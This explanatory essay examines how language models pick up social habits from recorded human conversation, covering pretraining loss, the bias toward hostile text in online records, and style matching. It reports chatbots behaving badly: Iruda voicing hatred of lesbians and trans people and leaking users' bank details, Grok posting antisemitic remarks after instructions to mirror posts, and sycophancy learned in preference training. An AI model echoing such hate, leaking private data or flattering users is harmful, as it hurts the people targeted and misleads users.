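# Can AI Systems Learn Good Social Skills from Ordinary Human Conversation?

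## The question, and how a language model learns from conversation

A language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots, predicts the next piece of text from the text before it, which also lets it write replies. Much of what a model learns about dealing with people comes from records of people dealing with each other, such as forum threads, emails, transcripts and film dialogue, which people rarely wrote to teach good behaviour.

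Suppose developers have trained a model on millions of these exchanges. One user tells it that her father is in hospital, another boasts about his salary, and a third calls it an idiot. People have answered messages like these kindly, drily, cruelly or not at all, so it is not obvious which of those habits the model will have learned.

*Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (Rashkin, Smith and colleagues, 2018) describes an early Facebook experiment with a model that had learned to predict replies from 1.7 billion conversations on Reddit, a large discussion site. When told that someone had come to the door with a gun the other day, the model replied, "I'm not sure if you're joking or not." After further training on about 20,000 conversations in which paid workers listened to each other's troubles, the same kind of model replied, "Oh no! What did you do?" The first reply may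 well be normal on a public forum, where a claim like that is often a joke, but it is a bad reply to a frightened friend.

### What social skill consists of

Social skill means knowing the norms of a situation and acting well on them. A social norm is a shared, usually unwritten expectation about what behaviour suits the situation. *Socially Aware Language Technologies* (Yang, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) describes social norms as a group's "shared standards of acceptable behavior".

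A model can know a social norm and still fail to follow it. It might state correctly that one congratulates a friend on a promotion, and then respond to news of a promotion by asking about the new job. Rashkin and colleagues use nearly this example, in which a reply stays on topic but doesn't acknowledge the speaker's feeling, as "Congrats! That's great!" would have. *Can You Put it All Together* (2020) describes the related difficulty of judging whether a remark calls for information or empathy, and sometimes fitting both into one reply.

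Social skill also requires good timing. Yang and colleagues describe turn-taking as knowing "whether, when, and how to respond", and warn that conversation without it comes across as stilted and rude. People also need to be both tactful and honest, since a friend with a hopeless business plan needs some encouragement but also needs to hear that the plan is hopeless. And because everyone makes mistakes eventually, social skill includes repair, which means noticing a mistake, admitting it and putting it right. One of the experimental models in the Facebook study answered the gun story with "I'm glad to hear that." The raters scored only single replies, so the study didn't show how the model would have handled the friend's reaction.

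Researchers also divide the field in other ways. *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses a test in which models play characters with private goals. The test scores seven things: believability, the relationship, knowledge gained, secrets kept, social rules, material benefit and whether the character got what it wanted. Haggling well counts for a lot in this test, but honesty has no score of its own, so a model with a high total can still lack much of what people mean by social skill.

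### Pretraining: the likely reply wins

In 2010 the cartoonist Scott Adams imagined an invisible alien who sits in a bar and understands every conversation in it. Language Log's *The art of conversation* quotes him asking whether the alien would ever learn to tell a good conversationalist from a poor one.

Pretraining puts a language model in roughly the alien's position. It is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of existing text. The text comes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every position the model gives a probability to each possible next token. After "So long and thanks for", to borrow an example from Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a model might give 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". Training then compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the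 model to lower a quantity called the loss:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is all the text before it. The loss is small when the model assigns high probability to what people wrote.

A small invented case shows what this does to manners. A woman posts that she has failed her driving test for the third time. The training text holds ten replies to posts just like hers: seven say "Skill issue", an internet taunt meaning that she is simply bad at it, and three say "Oh no, sorry." The logarithms of the token probabilities add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole reply, so each reply can stand as one unit. Now compare three models, using natural logarithms:

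- A model that gives the taunt 0.7 and the sympathy 0.3 has a loss of −(7 log 0.7 + 3 log 0.3), or about 6.1 over the ten replies.
- A kinder model, with 0.3 on the taunt and 0.7 on the sympathy, has a loss of about 9.5.
- A model that is nearly always kind, with 0.99 on the sympathy, has a loss of about 32.3.

Training pushes towards the 0.7 model because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. The loss doesn't measure kindness, so if seven of the ten replies had been sympathetic, training would have favoured sympathy for the same reason.

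If developers sample the finished model's replies in proportion to their probabilities, the woman gets the taunt seven times in ten, but if they always take the most probable reply, she gets it every time. The most common kind of reply in the data then becomes the only kind the model gives. More encouragingly, the probabilities also depend on the preceding text, $x_{<t}$, which includes the whole setting. In a support group for nervous drivers, most replies are presumably gentle, and a model that predicts well has to reflect that. The model that pretraining produces, called a base model, can therefore produce either reply, and the surrounding text strongly affects which one it gives.

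Real measurements resemble the toy case. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) gave Reddit threads to a small model trained on Reddit, then checked the replies with a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. The classifier flagged the model's replies as unsafe about as often as replies written by people (17.8% against 18.5%), even though a cruder check, a list of banned words, flagged far fewer of the model's replies (4.4% against 12.9%).

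### Fine-tuning and preference training

Jurafsky and Martin describe two further stages after pretraining. One is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller set of examples that somebody has chosen. The loss can stay the same as in pretraining.

A small amount of fine-tuning on conversations can improve a model's replies considerably. In the study by Rashkin and colleagues, pretraining on Reddit took two days on 32 graphics processors, while fine-tuning on the paid conversations took one hour on a single processor. Human raters scored how well the replies showed understanding of the speaker's feelings, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rose from 2.31 to 3.25 after fine-tuning, while replies written by people scored 4.19. However, the raters judged the model on the same kind of conversation used in fine-tuning, so the gain is weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

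Preference training rewards replies that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly. The data often consist of pairs of replies to the same message, with one reply in each pair marked as better, and training raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists a set of such pairs among the training data for a recent open model. This is the first stage at which the training signal depends on how a reply strikes the person judging it. Because people tend to approve of being agreed with, this stage can also teach sycophancy, which means putting agreement or flattery ahead of truth or the person's interests.

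Wang and colleagues point out that humans learn social skills by imitation and interaction. For example, someone who says something hurtful can see that the other person is upset. In pretraining, a language model learns only by imitation. Preference training adds a limited form of interaction, in which the consequence of a remark is a rater's score.

### The kinds of conversational data

Ordinary conversation, for the purpose of this question, is talk between people that nobody produced in order to train a machine. Developers who want conversational data use a good deal else besides. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *OdysSim*, gathered 62 public datasets with 21.4 million interactions in order to train models that behave like people, and their collection, together with other projects, gives a fair idea of the range:

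- Public threads, such as Reddit discussions or Wikipedia editors arguing over whether to delete an article. They are plentiful, and people write them in front of an audience.
- Private messages, including email. Rashkin and colleagues cite research that people share more intense and more negative feelings here than in public, but privacy keeps most of this material out of reach.
- Recorded speech, from telephone calls to filmed face-to-face talk. *LUDIUS* (2026), a project on household robots, turns recordings of two people talking into training data and keeps the short acknowledgements, which the robot speaks or nods.
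- Film and television scripts. Professional writers make these up, and crime is overrepresented: Palmer and Schneier (2026), in *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak*, note that police dramas fill a quarter of prime-time television.
- People's chats with chatbots, as in the WildChat collection. The people are real, but they are talking to a machine, and the machine wrote the other half.
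- Paid conversations, which workers hold to order. For the Facebook study 810 American workers produced 24,850 of them, each about a situation tied to one of 32 emotions.

Chats with chatbots and paid conversations fall outside ordinary conversation, and scripts only imitate it. Some datasets also contain dialogue that language models wrote. How much of each kind of human conversation gets recorded has little to do with how much people talk that way. Zhou and colleagues concede that their collection consists largely of "performed" behaviour, meaning conversation typed for an audience.

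### From DialoGPT to current assistants

Programs could hold conversations long before they could learn from them. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by applying simple substitution rules to whatever the user typed. People confided in it anyway, and some asked Weizenbaum to leave the room while they did.

For *DialoGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) at Microsoft took GPT-2, a general language model by OpenAI, and trained it on 147 million exchanges from Reddit written between 2005 and 2017. Each exchange was one path through a discussion, from the opening post down to a final reply. The team removed replies that contained phrases from a large list of offensive ones, left out whole forums that seemed likely to offend, and removed the blandest replies. Then they asked judges which of two replies to a message was more likely to come from a human.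 The judges picked the medium-sized model's reply 45% of the time and the human reply 50% of the time. When a variant of the model re-ranked its candidate replies to avoid bland ones, the judges picked its reply 50% of the time and the human reply 46% of the time.

The team explained that odd result by saying that real replies are often erratic or refer to internet jokes the judges did not know. So the test measured how closely a reply matched the judges' idea of a typical human remark, not whether it was a good thing to say. Zhang and colleagues held back the code for generating replies because the output was occasionally toxic (rude, hateful or threatening), and they warned that the model might agree with unethical or offensive statements.

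A year later, Roller and colleagues trained a chatbot on 1.5 billion Reddit comments, then fine-tuned it on four sets of conversations that people were paid to have. These sets focused on personality, knowledge, empathy and the blending of all three. In their small model, the fine-tuning cut the share of unsafe replies to Reddit threads from 17.8% to 9.5%.

Today's assistants differ from these systems in their training data. Microsoft trained GPT-2 further on about 1.8 billion words, all from Reddit conversations. The family of models that *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes trains on about 22 trillion tokens in pretraining alone. Most of that is web text, and the developers chose the mixture based on the benchmark scores they expected it to produce. The Instella-MoE mixture emphasises web text, mathematics, code and science. Such mixtures include conversation mainly because the web happens to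 contain it.

Developers have also expanded the later stages of training. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes how they came to combine pretraining with supervised learning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning (training by reward) in "increasingly elaborate training pipelines". Much of this work aims to produce a helpful assistant with a consistent character across its replies, and the resulting models no longer sound much like Reddit. Zhou and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on generic assistant data wrote replies roughly twice as long as people's, with headings, bullet points and openers such as "I'd be happy to". In an example from Palmer and Schneier, ChatGPT responds to "I hate Beth!" by validating the feeling, offering to listen and then asking what is going on, at a length that nobody would sit through face to face.

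It is therefore open to dispute how much of such a system's social skill comes from ordinary conversation. The hopeful view is that written conversation is full of comfort, congratulations, refusals and apologies, and that a program cannot predict these replies well without learning the norms behind them. On this view, the base model already has the skill, and a modest amount of well-chosen dialogue is enough to bring it out, as in the Facebook study's single hour of fine-tuning.

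Palmer and Schneier worry that the written record shows people at their cruellest, because it permanently preserves every online quarrel but not the spoken reconciliation afterwards. A model that learns from this record starts with a distorted picture of how people treat each other. That picture shapes the model's later manners, even when those manners are rigid efforts to avoid behaving that way.

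## Which human conversations get recorded and used for training

That worry about the written record is part of a longer argument that Palmer and Schneier published in The Guardian in April 2026. They write that developers train models on writing and on scripted speech from films and television, but hardly ever on unscripted talk between people, which makes up most of the language that people produce. They also claim that people are more vicious on social media and in online chats than face to face.

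The essay compares this with the way people misjudge past societies. Cicero wrote 10% of all the Latin that survives, and his works contain 70% of the surviving Roman uses of the word "republic". That means he used the word about 21 times as often, page for page, as the other surviving authors. Anyone who treats the surviving texts as a fair sample of Roman talk will wrongly conclude that Romans in general were as obsessed with the republic as Cicero was.

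Palmer and Schneier are right that a huge amount of speech is missing from training data. As a rough guess, if five billion adults each speak 10,000 words a day, they produce 50 trillion words daily, more than twice the roughly 22 trillion tokens that the K2-Horizon developers used for pretraining. Almost nobody records any of it. Some developers do train speech models on recorded phone calls, but those recordings are a tiny fraction of what people say. The missing speech matters only if it differs from what people write down, so the rest of the argument depends on whether people really behave worse online and on how much hostility the record contains.

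### Whether people are crueller online

In 2004 the psychologist John Suler gave the name "online disinhibition effect" to people's tendency to say things online that they would hold back in person. He described a toxic form, such as abuse, and a benign one, such as telling strangers about one's troubles. AURA Lab's *online disinhibition effect* notes that Suler relied on observations of chat rooms, email and online communities, not on a controlled experiment.

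Lapidot-Lefler and Barak ran such an experiment in 2012, separating the effects of anonymity, invisibility and lack of eye contact. They found that lack of eye contact contributed most to hostile messages. If that holds generally, making people post under their real names would do little to make recorded conversations kinder. The finding also raises doubt about whether phone calls belong among the warmer settings, where Palmer and Schneier place them, since callers can't see each other's eyes either.

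Research on political arguments contradicts the disinhibition account. In 2021, Alexander Bor and Michael Bang Petersen published eight studies, using surveys in the United States and Denmark and experiments in the United States. They expected online settings to make people more aggressive. According to Khan's summary in *Does the Internet Make Us Hostile?*, they instead found that people who were hostile in online political discussions were equally hostile offline. In one experiment, participants rated the offensiveness of the same political comments, which the researchers randomly described as coming from an online or an offline discussion. Participants did not seem to exaggerate the hostility of online remarks.

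In Aarhus University's *The internet does not turn people into trolls*, Petersen argues that online politics feels so much nastier because aggressive people are more visible there. Online arguments take place in large public networks, where far more people notice an aggressive person than would notice the same person offline.

The pattern also appears outside rich Western countries. Bor, Marie and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,202 people in 30 countries for *Social media users experience more political hostility*. In every country, the respondents who were hostile online were also hostile offline, and they cared more than others about status. Respondents themselves reported how often they had ridiculed, cursed at, humiliated or harassed someone. To check for dishonesty, the team ran a follow-up experiment with a virtual dice game. Dolan (2026) reports in *Social media users tend to face more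 political hostility* that the experiment gave evidence of honest answers.

These studies don't fully rule out disinhibition. They concern politics, and a man who is equally rude about taxes at dinner and on Facebook might still mock a stranger's singing only on Facebook. The 30-country result also shows only that the same people tend to be hostile online and offline, which would be true even if all of them were somewhat more hostile online.

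The dispute matters less for training data than one might expect, because the record can exaggerate hostility even if nobody behaves any worse online. Four people hear an insult at a kitchen table, but the same insult on a public forum reaches thousands of readers and, eventually, the programs that collect web text for training. The dispute does affect the remedy, because if Bor and Petersen are right, adding transcripts of family arguments about politics would bring in much the same hostility.

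### How much of the record is hostile

Most of what people post online is not hostile, at least by the usual measures. Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues examined about 500 million comments from eight platforms, with the oldest comments dating from 1989, in *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* (2024). They used Perspective API, a Google classifier that estimates how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic, and counted comments scoring above 0.6 as toxic. The toxic share was below 10% in most of the collections of comments. It was 1% in Reddit discussions of science and 19% in the news and politics sections of Voat, an unmoderated site.

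More recent measurements of single communities vary even more. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) counted 946 toxic conversations out of 124,757, or about 0.76%, on GitHub, where programmers discuss code. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) found a toxic share of 22.2% in the community around otome games (romance stories aimed mainly at women) on the Chinese network Weibo. That was more than six times the share among Weibo gamers overall.

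Korean news comments look even worse. For *Disproportionate Voices*, Kim and Noh (2026) collected 260 million comments posted between 2008 and 2020 on Naver News, South Korea's largest news portal. In a sample of these, a classifier trained on Korean marked 39% of comments from the least active users as uncivil or hateful, and 60% of those from the most active. Their software could collect only the most visible comments under the most-read stories, so these figures don't describe the site's comments as a whole.

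These percentages can't be used to rank communities, because they count different things. Some studies count comments and others count whole conversations, and a classifier that marks ordinary swearing will flag more text than one that looks for threats. Even with a single classifier, the result depends heavily on the cut-off. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (Kumar, Hancock and colleagues, 2022) applied Perspective API's "severe toxicity" score to comments by accounts with at least one very hostile post. Lowering the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.5 raised the toxic comments from 0.09% to 3.9% of all the comments in the study, about forty times as many.

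### A few bad people or many rude moments

The number of people behind the hostility also matters, because developers could in principle leave out a few awful accounts. Kumar and colleagues started from 2.2 billion Reddit comments posted between January 2020 and June 2021. They called an account abusive if it had ever posted a comment with a severe-toxicity score above 0.9. Only 3.1% of accounts were abusive by this definition, but they wrote 33.3% of all comments, about 16 times as many per account as everyone else. Their toxic comments, counted with a lower cut-off of 0.8, made up 0.8% of all comments.

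Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, asked Americans to guess what share of Reddit accounts are abusive. Across three studies, the average guess was about 41%, while the true figure was 3.1%. In the first study, participants were much better at guessing how much of Reddit's content those accounts wrote (38%, against the true 33%).

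Training a language model also gives more weight to people who write more. The loss is a sum over tokens, so someone who posts 500 comments counts a hundred times as much as someone who posts five of the same length, and people who only read don't count at all. A model trained on Reddit as it stood in 2020 would get about a third of its comments from the 3.1%.

However, "a few bad people" is too simple a description of the 3.1%. Heavy posters are more likely to meet the definition, because someone with 500 comments has had many more chances to lose her temper once. Abusive accounts also write all the toxic comments by definition, since Kumar and colleagues didn't count milder hostility from anyone else. This was reasonable, because when they checked by hand, the classifier was usually wrong about accounts with no very hostile post.

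When Lee and colleagues reanalysed the data with looser cut-offs, the share of accounts with at least one severely toxic comment rose from 3.1% to 33.1% at a cut-off of 0.5. Avalle and colleagues likewise found that most active users in their data had written at least one toxic comment. The two results are compatible if few people write the very worst comments but many are occasionally rude.

Most of the 3.1% are only occasionally abusive. In the median account, 2.9% of comments were toxic. Kumar and colleagues sorted about half of these accounts into groups, and the occasional offenders wrote 70% of the group's toxic comments. The serial offenders, who were toxic in about 18% of their comments, posted little and wrote only 3.1% of them. Deleting every serial offender would barely change the data, while deleting all the abusive accounts would remove a third of the conversation, most of it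 civil. This is one reason developers who remove hostile text usually judge the text and not its author.

Whether the most active users are also the most toxic depends on the platform. *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes* (Blumer and Kleinberg, 2024) compared nearly 500 million comments from Reddit and Wikipedia over 14 years. The most active users were the most toxic as a group on Reddit, but the least active were the most toxic on Wikipedia. Giving prolific users more weight therefore makes the Reddit data more toxic and may make the Wikipedia data less toxic.

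### How selection distorts the record

All these studies measure what people posted, so they can't show how it compares with unrecorded conversation. Even a modest difference in how likely different kinds of conversation are to be recorded can have a large effect on the recorded sample.

Take an invented town where people hold 10,000 conversations in a day, of which 300, or 3%, are hostile. Quarrels there tend to happen in public threads, and people like to pass them around. One in ten hostile conversations therefore ends up in the record, against one in a hundred of the others. That puts 30 hostile conversations and 97 others on record, so hostile conversations make up 30 out of 127, or about 24%. In general, if $p$ is the true share of hostile conversations and a hostile one is $k$ times as likely to enter the record, their share of the record is

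$$r = \frac{kp}{kp + (1 - p)}$$

With $p = 0.03$ and $k = 10$, this gives $0.3 / 1.27 \approx 0.24$. Pretraining pushes a model towards the frequencies in its text, so a model trained on the town's record would treat hostility as about eight times as common as it is.

The formula can also be used to calculate the true share of hostile talk from the recorded share. Suppose that 7% of a record is hostile, a typical figure for comments in the collections that Avalle and colleagues studied. If $k$ is 10, the true share is about 0.75%, and if $k$ is 1, it is also 7%. A bigger sample of forum posts can't show which value of $k$ is right, because that depends on talk outside the forum. The tenfold figure is made up for this example, and Palmer and Schneier offer no estimate of their own.

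They also point out that some reconciliations go unrecorded, which is a different kind of loss. Suppose two flatmates exchange forty angry text messages about the washing-up, and then one of them comes home with a pizza and apologises. The record contains only the messages. A model trained on it gets plenty of examples of how to continue a quarrel and none of how to end one, and this would be true even if quarrels were very rare. This seems the more serious loss for social skill, since repairing relationships is a large part of what the model is supposed to learn.

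Palmer and Schneier support this step with everyday experience, not data, and plenty of people do apologise in writing. There is also some evidence against the most pessimistic view, that online conversations steadily get worse until someone storms off. Avalle and colleagues found that longer threads contained a larger share of toxic comments, but the share stayed roughly level from the start of a thread to its end. However, people in those threads didn't necessarily repair their disagreements.

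The argument holds up best as a claim about missing material. Training data leaves out most human conversation and overrepresents prolific posters and what people say in public. The claim that it shows "humankind at our cruelest" is exaggerated, because most recorded comments are civil.

### Iruda, a chatbot made from private messages

Private messages seem like the obvious remedy, because people write them to someone they know, without an audience to impress, and they presumably contain some of the apologies too. Scatter Lab, a South Korean startup, tried training on private messages on a very large scale.

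In late 2020 Scatter Lab released Iruda, also spelled Lee Luda, a chatbot on Facebook Messenger with the persona of a 20-year-old student. Within a month it had more than 750,000 users. Scatter Lab trained it on conversations from KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging app. Couples had given their chats to another Scatter Lab service, Science of Love, which analysed them and gave dating advice, Asia Economy reported at the time.

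Scatter Lab trained the model behind its chatbot Iruda on about 9.4 billion KakaoTalk messages from around 600,000 users, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, an account of the privacy regulator's investigation. The company also built a bank of about 100 million messages that women in their twenties had sent. Iruda replied to users by picking a message from this bank, rather than composing sentences as current chatbots do.

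In January 2021, Scatter Lab shut Iruda down after many complaints. The Next Web's *Chatbot shut down after saying it ‘really hates lesbians’* (2021) reports that Iruda called lesbians "disgusting", used a racial slur for Black people and, when a user asked about trans people, answered, "Yuck, I really hate them." Iruda also revealed random names, addresses and bank account numbers from the dataset to users, according to the AI Incident Database.

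The leaked account numbers are the easiest failure to explain. Suppose a woman's boyfriend asks where he should send his half of the dinner bill. Her account number is the right reply, and a program that has learned which messages follow which questions is likely to pick it. But if Iruda sends the same message to a stranger who asks something similar, it is useless to him and breaches the woman's privacy, because the reply was suitable only between her and her boyfriend.

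The same goes for much of the warmth in private talk. "You idiot, go to bed" can be affectionate between two people who have been together for three years, but someone who has just told a chatbot about his insomnia might take it differently. Couples rarely write down what makes such remarks acceptable, including their history, their running jokes and the fact that they will see each other tomorrow. A model that learns only from the messages picks up the familiar tone but not the relationship that justified it.

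The hateful remarks need a further explanation, because contempt for trans people isn't acceptable between partners either. Privacy may be part of the cause. People can be less guarded with a partner than in public, so their private messages are likely to contain prejudices they would keep off a forum. Some of the messages may also have been jokes, quotations or part of an argument that the writer later took back. Iruda sent single messages without any such context, so each one came across as the sincere opinion of a cheerful student.

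Iruda is only one case, and an old one for this field. A current model would be less likely to repeat a message from its training data word for word. But any model that learns to talk from couples can pick up their habits without copying their messages. Some of those habits are inappropriate with strangers, and the transcripts seldom indicate which ones.

### What the regulator and the court decided

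When the complaints began, Scatter Lab said that "all data used for learning underwent de-identification", including the deletion of names, phone numbers and addresses (Asia Economy, *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues*). South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission investigated and found that Scatter Lab had neither deleted nor encrypted these details before it trained the model.

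The company had also posted AI models on GitHub from October 2019 to January 2021, together with 1,431 KakaoTalk messages. The messages revealed 22 first names and 34 locations, as well as people's gender and whether they were friends or lovers.

The larger question was whether users had consented. The terms of Scatter Lab's apps mentioned "new service development", and the company treated logging in as agreement to this. The commission decided that users could not have guessed from this phrase that a chatbot would learn from their messages or send them to other people, so Scatter Lab had used the data beyond the purpose it collected them for. Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* lists other violations. The company had collected data from children under 14 without their guardians' consent, processed information about people's sex lives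 without separate permission, and kept the data of users who had closed their accounts.

On 28 April 2021 the commission ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won, then about $92,900, for eight violations. That was about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 people whose messages went into the model. The commission had never before penalised an AI company for careless use of personal data, and its chairman said even the experts had disagreed about the case.

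In a lawsuit brought by users, the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled on 12 June 2025 that Scatter Lab had failed to obtain clear and meaningful consent. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the court rejected the company's defences that it had adequately pseudonymised the data (replaced or removed identifying details) and that training a chatbot counted as "scientific research", which Korean law exempts from the consent requirement.

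*South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (Lee, 2025) reports that the court awarded between 100,000 won (about $73) and 400,000 won per affected user, and that the company appealed. If all 600,000 people had sued and won the smallest award, the company would have owed 60 billion won, roughly 580 times the regulator's penalty. A company deciding whether to ask permission would presumably care more about that potential liability than about the penalty.

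In *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, an interview before the chatbot's relaunch, Scatter Lab said that it had rewritten the terms of Science of Love and was asking users for consent again. The company said it was also removing identifying details more strictly than the government suggested, with regular checks by outside experts, and training the chatbot to say only "completely new sentences" that were not in the database.

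Those changes address the privacy complaints better than the social ones. Generating new sentences should keep the program from repeating a real woman's entire message, though such models can still reproduce pieces of their training data. But a model can still learn the prejudices or misplaced intimacy of the original conversations and express them in new words. Renewed consent doesn't prevent this, since a couple can agree to share messages that no stranger should receive.

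### Where developers get conversation now

Public forums remain the easiest source of conversation, and their owners now charge for it. In 2024 Reddit agreed to license its users' posts to Google and OpenAI. Training on public posts is easier to defend than training on private chats, although someone who gave advice about a divorce in 2012 probably didn't write it with this use in mind.

The age of the posts also affects what a buyer gets. Blumer and Kleinberg found that before about 2013, Reddit and Wikipedia users tended to become less toxic the longer they stayed on the site, but in later years they tended to become more toxic. An archive that goes back to the early years therefore includes both kinds of users, while a developer who buys only recent posts gets mostly users who were becoming more toxic.

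Chatbot logs are a newer source, and they grow as more people use chatbots. *ShareChat* (2025) gathered public logs from five chatbot platforms and measured toxicity on both sides of each conversation. On all five, more toxic users tended to receive more toxic replies, with rank correlations between 0.45 and 0.66, where 1 is a perfect match. The models might be picking up the user's tone, or people who ask for a violent story might be getting one, as the correlations don't show which side started it.

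In either case, a developer who trains on such logs without care will teach the next model to match its users' tone. Public logs also have a selection problem, because people are more likely to publish an exchange that was funny, impressive or outrageous than one in which a chatbot helped them word a sympathy card.

The unscripted speech that Palmer and Schneier want is the hardest to get. They mention a startup that offers to pay people for recordings of their phone calls, but they call it a niche idea and expect that anything on a large scale would raise massive privacy concerns. Payment solves part of the Iruda problem, because someone who sells a recording at least knows what it is for. But the seller can't consent for the other speaker on the call. California, for example, requires everyone on a confidential call to agree before anyone records it. Under the South Korean decisions, the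 agreement must also name the use, and a vague line about new services is not enough.

Informed consent can also make the data less complete. Two sisters who know that a company will listen to their call may put off an argument about their mother's care. The recording would then lack the reconciliation too, which was already missing from written records.

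## What a model copies when it imitates human speakers

Developers collect conversations from millions of people with very different manners. A language model trained on them reproduces that variety instead of averaging it, and its manners depend on the context. Suppose that half the people in an office end their emails with "Kind regards" and the other half with "xx". A model trained on these emails will write "Kind regards" about half the time and "xx" the other half, rather than a blend like "Kind xx", which nobody writes. If the email starts with "Dear Dr Osei", the model will nearly always write "Kind regards".

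What the model learns is a mixture of speakers:

$$p(\text{reply} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_k p(k \mid \text{context})\; p(\text{reply} \mid \text{context}, k)$$

Here $k$ stands for a kind of speaker, and $p(k \mid \text{context})$ is the chance that the person replying in this context is of that kind. The other factor is the chance that such a speaker would give this particular reply. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to describe text that many people have written. To predict such text well, a model has to behave roughly as if it stored a list of speakers, though it doesn't actually store one.

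### A hostile opening calls up a hostile speaker

Take an invented forum about home repairs. Its patient members insult the person they are answering 2% of the time, and its hot-tempered members do so 80% of the time. Patient members write 95% of the replies to polite questions. But when someone asks, "Which of you idiots told me to use this glue?", most of the patient members scroll past, and hot-tempered members write 70% of the replies. The chance of an insulting reply is then:

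- after a polite question, 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.80, or about 6%
- after the question about the glue, 0.30 × 0.02 + 0.70 × 0.80, or about 57%

Each kind of forum member treats rude and polite people the same way. Rude people get different treatment overall only because a different mix of members replies to them, and a model that imitates the forum well will reproduce that difference.

A speaker's earlier remarks also affect what a model predicts the speaker will say next. Suppose that 5% of speakers are hot-tempered, and that they are four times as likely as patient speakers to make a curt remark. One curt remark then raises the chance that the speaker is hot-tempered from 5% to 17%, and three raise it to 77% (treating the remarks as independent for each kind of speaker). In a chat, the model's own replies become part of the context for its later ones, so a base model that happens to start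 out curt will probably stay curt.

Base models pick up hostility from their prompts. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Their base versions tended to answer offensive prompts with toxic text, in some cases with a probability above 98%. Versions trained further to follow instructions still did this sometimes, but much less.

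Most users don't provoke a chatbot much. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng (2026) examined 777,000 English conversations and estimated that about 0.9% of users' messages contained mistreatment of the chatbot. The conversations came from a service where people test and compare models, so the rate in everyday use may well differ. Insults and threats also built up during a session, which gives a model a good deal of hostile text to match later on.

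### Matching a partner's style

People adjust their speech to the person they are talking to, often without noticing. Linguists call this convergence. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) tested whether language models do this too. They gave 16 models the first five turns of a two-person conversation and had each model continue as one of the speakers. The conversations were everyday dialogues by learners of English, film scripts and radio interviews. Because they had the original human replies, they could check whether the model or the human had moved closer to the other speaker's style.

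One measure compares the lengths of two turns, $a$ and $b$, using the score $1 - |a - b|/(a + b)$. A 30-word reply to a 10-word remark scores 0.5, and a 10-word reply scores 1. Another counts how many of the reply's words are new. Testing 16 models on three sets of conversations gave 48 comparisons for each measure. The models matched their partner's length significantly more closely than people did in 30 of the 48, and they reused significantly more of their partner's words in 38.

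Base models generally converged more than instruction-trained models, although the instruction-trained ones tended to repeat names more. Blevins and colleagues suspect the cause is pretraining on whole documents, many of which have a single author and keep to one style. People converge for social reasons, such as wanting to get on with someone, and they know when not to, as when a good nurse replies calmly to a panicked message written in capitals.

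The results also give the mixture account some more direct support. On most measures, the models' first replies resembled the earlier turns of the speaker they had replaced more than those of the other person, as the human replies did. So the models were matching the speaker they had replaced, not just repeating the style of the most recent turn. However, none of these conversations was spontaneous, and the study measured style, not kindness or hostility.

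### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts publicly on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI apologised and blamed outdated code, which had been active for 16 hours. According to the statement in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), this code had left Grok open to influence from whatever people were posting on X, extremist opinions included. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* adds that an old instruction had slipped into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation. It led Grok to mirror the tone and context of the posts it was answering.

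The mixture formula predicts this. If a model is given a thread of extremist posts to continue in the same tone, the most likely next speaker is another extremist.

Other instructions besides the mirroring one also influenced Grok. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* quotes one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the holiday weekend before the incident, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. People who say they aren't afraid to offend aren't typical of people in general, so these instructions would have narrowed the range of speakers Grok imitated even before it read any posts. Nobody outside xAI can tell how much each instruction contributed.

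xAI stressed that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model". This is right in the sense that the company hadn't retrained the model that week. But an instruction can only bring out a speaker whom the model is already able to imitate, so the explanation doesn't clear the training data.

### How a model can do better than the people it copies

A model that imitates people can inherit their faults, but it can also outperform every person it learned from. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) explains when this happens.

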